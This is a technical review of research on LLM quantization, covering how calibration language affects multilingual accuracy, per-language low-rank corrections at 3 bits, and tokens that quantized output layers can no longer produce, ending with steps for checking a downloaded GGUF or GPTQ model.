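Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, found no significant effect of calibration language in a much larger model. They took a popular, mostly English sample text for importance matrices, removed the parts in other languages, and had GPT-4o translate the rest into Norwegian. They also made a Malayalam version. They used the importance matrix from each version to quantize Llama-3.3-70B to 4-, 3- and 2-bit K-quant formats, then tested all the quantized models in English and Norwegian on MixEval, a mixture of existing benchmarks.

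No result on the multiple-choice questions was close to significant; the lowest p-value was 0.24. On the free-form questions, two of the twelve comparisons had p-values below 0.05. Both came from the 2-bit copies answering in English, one with the Norwegian matrix and one with the Malayalam matrix. Neither stayed significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The test was too small to detect a realistic difference at 4 bits. Each part had 2,000 items, which gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points at an accuracy of about 80%. A real difference would have to be about 3.3 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold. Lee and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization lowered this model's MMLU score by only 0.6 points, and the choice of matrix is unlikely to matter more than quantization itself. Comparing the copies answer by answer would have been more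 sensitive, but if 5% of answers differed, the smallest detectable difference would still be about 1.9 points.

The title also claims more than the tests support. Borgersen and Goodwin compared the three matrices with one another, but they didn't test whether quantization harmed Norwegian more than English. It could have done so with every matrix, even if the matrices performed equally well. The researchers also didn't test the model in Malayalam, which Llama 3.3 doesn't officially support and which is far less like English than Norwegian is.

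A benefit may be easier to find with fewer bits. *Bielik 7B v0.1* (2024), the report on a Polish model, compares 3-bit copies made with and without a Polish-English matrix. In Polish, the matrix reduced the average fall in the probability of the correct token from 0.92 to 0.39 percentage points. The report doesn't test an English matrix, so this doesn't show that the improvement came from the Polish text. In Marie and Fujita's translations from Bengali, different calibration text helped the 2-bit copy but not the 4-bit one.

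### Corrections for eight languages at 3 bits

Much larger gaps between languages appear when small models go down to 3 bits. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, quantized Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with GPTQ, using groups of 128 weights and 128 English passages from C4. Thomas then trained a small correction for each language except English. For each table of weights, the corrected output is

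y = W_q x + ½ A B x

where x is the input and W_q holds the quantized weights. A has only two columns and B only two rows, so each correction adds just 0.12% to the number of weights, or about 7 MB. A starts at zero, which means the correction initially does nothing. Training then adjusts A and B to predict the next token in 256 passages of the language, which takes under 20 minutes on one graphics card. When the model runs, the software switches on the correction for the user's language.

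The table shows how many times quantization multiplied perplexity and how much of the increase the correction removed:

| Language | Qwen, 3-bit | Llama, 3-bit | Qwen, removed | Llama, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35 | 1.39 | – | – |
| Spanish | 1.60 | 1.66 | 36% | 52% |
| French | 1.64 | 1.71 | 38% | 54% |
| Russian | 2.12 | 2.39 | 57% | 72% |
| Chinese | 2.39 | 2.89 | 71% | 76% |
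| Hindi | 2.73 | 2.14 | 83% | 69% |
| Japanese | 3.04 | 2.79 | 70% | 73% |
| Korean | 3.49 | 3.00 | 75% | 77% |
| Arabic | 4.37 | 3.65 | 79% | 80% |

In Qwen, Arabic perplexity rose from 8.0 to 34.9, and the correction lowered it to 13.7. Thomas attributes the differences between languages to the English calibration text, but every copy used the same English text. The effect of the text can't be separated from the effect of having only 3 bits, because the experiment had no copy calibrated on other languages or made by plain rounding.

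### The same losses on three scales

Thomas also measured accuracy on Global MMLU, with about 14,040 four-option questions per language. Whether quantization harmed English less than other languages depends on how one expresses the loss:

| Model | Language | Full precision | 3-bit | Points lost | Relative to score | Margin above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | English | 64.7 | 41.8 | 22.9 | 35% | 42% |
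| | Japanese | 52.1 | 30.7 | 21.4 | 41% | 21% |
| | Korean | 50.0 | 28.1 | 21.9 | 44% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | English | 55.5 | 39.9 | 15.6 | 28% | 49% |
| | Japanese | 41.6 | 30.4 | 11.2 | 27% | 33% |

English lost the most percentage points in both models but the smallest share of its score above chance. Guessing would give 25%. Qwen's English score fell from 39.7 points above that to 16.8, while its Korean score fell from 25.0 points above to 3.1. With this many questions, noise can't explain the difference.

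The margin above chance is the better measure here, because Korean accuracy started only 25 points above chance and fell almost to chance. The quantized model does little better than guessing in Korean but is still of some use in English. But the greater loss of margin doesn't prove that rounding disturbed the model's Korean more than its English. The model was less confident in its Korean answers to begin with, and errors of the same size reverse more answers when confidence is low.

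### Damage in early and late layers

The corrections restored accuracy much less than perplexity. Averaged over the eight languages, they recovered 28% of the lost accuracy in Qwen and 17% in Llama, although Llama recovered slightly more of its perplexity. To explain this, Thomas compared each layer's outputs before and after quantization:

relative error = ‖y_original − y_3-bit‖ / ‖y_original‖

The largest errors were in layers 18 to 30 of Qwen's 36 and layers 7 to 14 of Llama's 28, counting from zero. Thomas argues that errors in early layers spread through the later ones and spoil the intermediate steps needed to answer a question, while errors in late layers mainly distort the choice of the next token, which is easier to correct.

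To test this, Thomas trained corrections for only the first or the second half of each network. In Llama, correcting the first half reversed more of the rise in perplexity than correcting every layer, as the theory predicts, but it recovered only 9.5% of the lost accuracy, against 17% for all layers. Correcting only layers 7 to 14 reversed 37% of the rise in perplexity, against 45% for all layers.

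The theory fits Qwen less well. Qwen's worst layers are all in the second half, yet correcting that half worked slightly less well than correcting the first. Thomas attributes this to the damaged band being too broad for either half to cover, but layers 18 to 30 fit entirely within the second half. Correcting early layers may be more useful in general, because every later layer benefits.

Some of these figures are also hard to reconcile. Correcting all layers removed 71% of Qwen's perplexity increase in Chinese in the main experiment but only 19% in this one, although the stated settings were the same. Repeating the training with different random seeds changed that percentage by only about one point, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

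### Repair or fine-tuning

Training on Arabic text could make almost any model better at predicting Arabic text, whether or not quantization had damaged it. The test passages also came from the same web collections as the training passages, so training may have partly fitted the corrections to the style of those pages.

This could account for much of the improvement in French but little of it in Arabic. If the training lowered any model's perplexity by 5%, that would explain 0.8 of the 2.4 points that the correction recovered in Qwen's French, but only 1.7 of the 21.2 points in its Arabic. The accuracy gains also suggest that the correction repaired some of the damage from quantization. Qwen's Korean score rose from 28.1% to 35.9%, and the model could hardly have learned the 57 subjects in the test from 256 web passages.

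The evidence that the repair has to be specific to each language is weaker. Thomas trained one shared correction on Arabic, Japanese, Korean and French. It removed 64.6% of the perplexity increase on average, compared with 65.4% for the separate corrections. The separate corrections did 3 to 9 points better in Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and 16 points worse in French.

Training the same corrections on the unquantized model would show how much of the improvement comes from fine-tuning alone. A second useful control would be a correction for English, which Thomas left out although English lost 22.9 points of accuracy. Measuring KL divergence from the original model would also help, because a repaired model should move closer to the original and not just predict the text better. In *Recover-LoRA*, Das, Patwari and Sirasao aim more directly at repair by training their corrections to match the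 original model's outputs.

The method also helped less in a larger model. In Qwen2.5-7B at 3 bits, the corrections recovered only 8.5% of the accuracy lost outside English, and larger corrections with longer training made results worse in every language.

### The gap without calibration text

Calibration can't explain the whole language gap, because gaps also appear with methods that use no calibration text. NF4, one such method, harmed Swahili more than English in all four small models Soualhi tested.

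The perplexities in *Calibrating Beyond English* allow a rough estimate of how much English calibration text contributes to the gap between English and the other languages under 4-bit GPTQ. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 28 percentage points with English calibration text and 12 with plain rounding, so the English text accounts for about 16 points, or a little over half. In Qwen2.5-7B, it accounts for the entire gap, which was only 4 points. With AWQ, changing the language of the calibration text made a difference of a few percent at most. For importance matrices at 4 bits, nobody has run a test large enough to detect a small effect.

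## Tokens a quantized model can no longer produce

Quantization can make it impossible for a model to choose certain tokens, whatever the prompt. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, calls these silenced tokens and found hundreds of them in 8-bit copies of several models. In one multilingual model, most of them were Thai. The counts are mostly exact, but there is little evidence that users would notice the loss at 8 or 4 bits.

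### How a token wins

The output layer has one row of weights per token. It receives the hidden state, a list of activations as long as one row. To score a token, the layer multiplies each weight in the token's row by the matching activation and adds up the products. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score.

Some rows can never win. Suppose a token's row w is a weighted average of other rows, with weights λ that are not negative and add up to 1. For any hidden state h, its score is then the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores:

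w · h = Σ λⱼ (wⱼ · h) ≤ the highest of the other scores

The convex hull of a set of rows is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A token whose row lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' rows can never get the highest score.

Rounding can create such tokens by making two rows identical. In this example each row has only two numbers, and the largest number in the table is 0.70, so 4-bit rounding uses a scale of 0.10:

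| Token | Original row | Score for h = (1, 0) | Score for h = (0, 1) | Rounded row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.52, 0.31) | 0.52 | 0.31 | (0.5, 0.3) |
| B | (0.48, 0.33) | 0.48 | 0.33 | (0.5, 0.3) |
| C | (−0.60, 0.20) | −0.60 | 0.20 | (−0.6, 0.2) |
| D | (0.10, −0.70) | 0.10 | −0.70 | (0.1, −0.7) |

Before rounding, A has the highest score for the first hidden state and B for the second. After rounding, their scores are equal for every hidden state, so neither can have the highest score alone. A program that settles ties by position in the vocabulary would still produce A, but never B. Pappalardo counts both as silenced, which inflates the totals slightly. At 8 bits, ties could account for at most 33 of the 264 silenced tokens in one copy of Llama-3.2-1B and 5 of the 834 in one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

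Such collisions are rarer than a two-dimensional example suggests. Each row in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and all of them must match after rounding for two rows to become identical. Rows also rarely end up inside the hull by chance. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) calculated in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* that 10,000 rows of random numbers should contain no trapped row once each has more than about 30 numbers. They then checked 150 unquantized models and found trapped tokens in 13, all translation models. Nearly all of these tokens were rare fragments or noise.

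### Three checks

Grivas and colleagues used linear programming to determine whether any hidden state lets a given token win. This gives an exact answer but is slow for a large vocabulary, so Pappalardo combines three quicker checks:

- **A winning hidden state.** If a search finds a hidden state for which the token beats all others, the token is safe.
- **The distance to the hull.** If the search fails, the program tries to write the token's row as a weighted average of the others. The remaining gap limits how far the token could ever win. If the gap is tiny, the program flags the token as possibly silenced.
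- **An identical row.** If another row matches exactly, neither token can win outright, which proves that both are silenced.

The second check relies on this equality, where d is the distance from the token's row to the hull:

d = max over ‖h‖ ≤ 1 of minⱼ (w − wⱼ) · h

The right side is the largest margin by which the token's score can exceed the next-highest score when the hidden state has length at most 1. If the distance is zero, the token can never score higher than every other token.

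The proven cases give a lower bound, and adding the flagged tokens gives an upper bound. For plain rounding down to 3 bits, the two bounds are equal in nearly all settings.

A model may still never choose a "safe" token, because the rest of the model may never produce the hidden state that would give that token the highest score. The number of tokens a model never chooses in practice could therefore be much larger.

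### Counts by model and script

Pappalardo used round-to-nearest with several ways of setting the scales. At 8 bits, Llama-3.2-1B lost between 160 and 284 tokens and Qwen2.5-0.5B between 830 and 834. The table shows the new losses at 8 bits with a single scale for the whole output layer:

| Kind of token | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
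| Thai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 550 | 0 | 196 |
| Chinese characters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 | 0 | 26 |
| Arabic and Hebrew | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 17 |
| Cyrillic | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin | 0 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Reserved or padding | 0 | 235 | 254 | 138 | 0 | 47 |
| Other | 0 | 15 | 19 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 0 | 264 | 287 | 834 | 0 | 298 |

Almost all the tokens Llama loses are reserved ones, which its developers set aside for special purposes. Qwen2.5-0.5B loses 550 of its 2,550 Thai tokens but only 12 of its 94,739 Latin ones.

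Going from 4 bits to 3 made surprisingly little difference to the number of tokens these two models could no longer produce. With one scale per row, Llama-3.2-1B lost 290 tokens at 4 bits and 322 at 3 bits, and Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 837 and 844. Giving each group of 32 weights its own scale barely changed the 4-bit counts.

GPT-2, an older model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, lost none until it was quantized to 3 bits. At that precision, with a single scale for the whole layer, it lost 175 tokens, 70 of which were digits, years or other numbers.

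### Why rarely trained tokens collide

Most of the silenced tokens in Llama and Qwen almost never appeared in the training data. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text, so the vocabulary can contain such tokens. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. Alibaba built Qwen's tokenizer by adding tens of thousands of tokens to one of OpenAI's, and the additions include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that never appear in normal text.

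Each training step raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all others. These tokens are never the correct one, so training only lowers their scores. This pushes their rows in nearly the same direction, so the rows end up similar. Land and Bartolo use this similarity to detect such tokens.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 1,400 rows form a tight cluster at full precision, with gaps of 0.00001 to 0.0001 between neighbours. Rounding to 8 bits makes nearby rows identical to rows in the cluster. Row length almost perfectly predicts which tokens this affects. In this model, the rows for tokens it can no longer produce have a median length of 0.31, compared with 0.46 for the rest.

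The count of 834 excludes the whole cluster on the assumption that its rows were lost before quantization, although only four of them had exact duplicates. Including the cluster brings the total to about 2,235 silenced rows after rounding. Qwen2.5-1.5B already has 2,233 silenced rows at full precision. Nearly all of them are exact duplicates, which explains why 8-bit rounding adds none. The two models share a vocabulary, so their silenced tokens are probably mostly the same.

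Thai is affected most because its tokens are under-trained as a group, with a median row length of 0.30. The medians for Korean, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese are between 0.40 and 0.47, close to the overall median. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost none of its 4,149 Cyrillic, 3,594 Korean or 1,471 Japanese tokens at 8 bits, so a non-Latin script isn't enough on its own to cause losses.

Pappalardo nevertheless lists Korean first among the affected languages, with 964 silenced tokens, or 27%. That figure combines every setting tested, down to 2 bits. It can't come from the 4-bit and 3-bit copies with one scale per row, which each lost fewer than 850 tokens across all scripts. The evidence for the pattern also comes from only one vocabulary, which the Qwen2.5 models share.

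### What disappears from the text

Losing a token matters only if the model would otherwise have produced it. Pappalardo ran the tokenizers on 2,000 Wikipedia articles in each of 34 languages. Qwen's tokenizer never produced any of the tokens that the 0.5B model had lost at 8 bits. The character strings of 545 of the lost Thai tokens did occur, about 466,000 times in total, but the tokenizer always split the text in other ways. If it did the same with the training text, the unquantized model would not have learned to produce these tokens, and losing them has almost no effect.

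Across 32 million positions in this text, no silenced token was the correct next token for the 8-bit copies of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B or Qwen2.5-7B. A similar check of Qwen at 4 bits on mixed English and Chinese text also found no errors. These results give little support to Pappalardo's warning that a quantized model may have lost the ability to write in some languages. Other kinds of text, such as code or chat messages, might contain a few of the silenced tokens.

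Accuracy in Thai didn't fall either. On Belebele's reading questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 32.1% at full precision and 35.3% with an 8-bit output layer. This is weak evidence, because guessing scores 25% and each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. More importantly, a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether the model can still write Thai.

The only demonstrated harm is in GPT-2. In 400 Wikipedia articles, the original model correctly chose a digit at 52 positions where the 3-bit copy could not produce that digit. But 3-bit rounding had ruined GPT-2 anyway. Its perplexity rose from 51 to more than 10¹⁶ even with a separate scale for each row.

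All these counts are for greedy decoding. Many chat programs instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so they can still pick a silenced token, because its probability stays above zero. If A and B in the example tie for the top score, such a program would pick each equally often. A model can also spell out a word from smaller tokens when it can't produce the word as a single token.

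Ordinary rounding errors remove far more tokens from actual output. Pappalardo compared Qwen2.5-0.5B with a 4-bit bitsandbytes copy whose output layer was unquantized, so no token became impossible to choose. The copy still made a different choice at 29.4% of positions in 500 documents, and it never chose 1,842 tokens that the original chose at least once. Nearly all of these were in Latin script. The copy probably also chose some tokens that the original never did, but Pappalardo doesn't count those, so the net loss is unknown.

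### Which formats quantize the output layer

Whether a downloaded model has lost tokens the original could produce depends mainly on how its format stores the output layer. Kocabay, Akkuş and Yüksel (2026), in *ARCHead*, found that AWQ and NF4 copies of Qwen3-8B both kept this layer at 16 bits. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes this as typical for bitsandbytes. In Pappalardo's tests, AWQ itself caused no such losses. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 75 tokens, but only because the software had converted the output layer from one 16-bit format to another.

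The public GPTQ files that Pappalardo inspected keep the output layer at 16 bits, but the GPTQModel program rounds it to 8 bits by default. With that default, Qwen2.5-0.5B could no longer produce 180 tokens, while Llama-3.2-1B lost none. With a 4-bit GPTQ output layer, Qwen lost 796 tokens and Llama lost 91.

GGUF files normally quantize the output layer. According to llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*, the default is the 6-bit format Q6_K, even in a file labelled 4-bit. Several of the smallest formats use 5 bits for this layer, and a few special cases use 8. Pappalardo didn't count silenced tokens in GGUF files. For Qwen2.5-0.5B the number would probably be close to 830, since the 8-bit and 4-bit counts are almost the same.

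Quantizing the output layer can do other, larger harm, because no later layer can compensate for the errors. Kocabay and colleagues found that applying plain rounding to only this layer raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity by 1.7% at 8 bits and 15% at 4 bits. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) found that perplexity at 4 bits rose from 11.65 to 40.57 in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini but changed little in Gemma and Qwen3.5.

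Kadav and colleagues reduced Phi's perplexity to 16.28 by subtracting the same list of numbers from every row before rounding. This lowers all scores equally, so the unrounded model's probabilities stay the same, but the rounding errors change. The method may not prevent silencing, because nearly identical rows stay just as close together.

### Word endings

In a language such as Turkish or Russian, a token that a quantized model can no longer produce could be a word ending. Land and Bartolo list two endings among the under-trained tokens of Llama-3-70B: *итися*, which ends many Ukrainian reflexive verbs, and *ilmaktadir*, the Turkish passive ending *-ılmaktadır* typed without the letter *ı*. Grivas and colleagues found the Russian word for "preliminary" with its last letter missing among the trapped tokens in unquantized translation models. The tokenizer rarely produced that piece, so the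 model could write the word with other tokens.

A quantized model could make grammatical mistakes if it can no longer produce a token that the tokenizer normally uses for a whole word ending. The model would have to build the ending from smaller tokens, a spelling that was rare in its training data, and might produce a different ending instead. This problem doesn't arise for endings that the tokenizer already splits.

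The counts by script don't show how many of the silenced tokens are Turkish or Finnish endings, because they group both languages with English under "Latin". Someone would have to list the silenced tokens that serve as endings and count how often they appear in ordinary tokenized Turkish, Finnish and Russian text. They would then have to test whether the quantized model still writes the right form where one of these tokens is the correct next token. Minimal pairs would not detect the problem, because they don't require the model to choose a token. The Wikipedia results suggest that such cases are very rare at 8 bits.

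### Checking a downloaded model

The check needs only the model's files and some text in the language of interest:

1. Find out how the file stores the output layer. In the settings of a GPTQ model, such as the example *quantize config*, the entry `"lm_head": false` means that the layer is unquantized. In a GGUF file, look at the format of `output.weight`. If that table is missing, the model uses `token_embd.weight` for both input and output. If the layer is still in its original 16-bit format, quantization has silenced nothing.
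2. Otherwise, restore the rounded weights and search for identical rows. Do the same with the original model and subtract the tokens that already had duplicates there. Pappalardo's published code also runs the other two checks, which take from a few minutes to a couple of hours on a consumer graphics card.
3. Run the tokenizer over text in the language of interest and count how often the silenced tokens occur. Reserved tokens and padding usually don't matter.

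If a quantized model can no longer produce important tokens, a copy with a 16-bit output layer avoids the losses that quantization introduced. According to llama.cpp's *quantize* page, the option `--leave-output-tensor` keeps `output.weight` unquantized when making a GGUF file from the original model. This option has no effect on models that share one table for input and output, but `--output-tensor-type` sets the format of the shared table.
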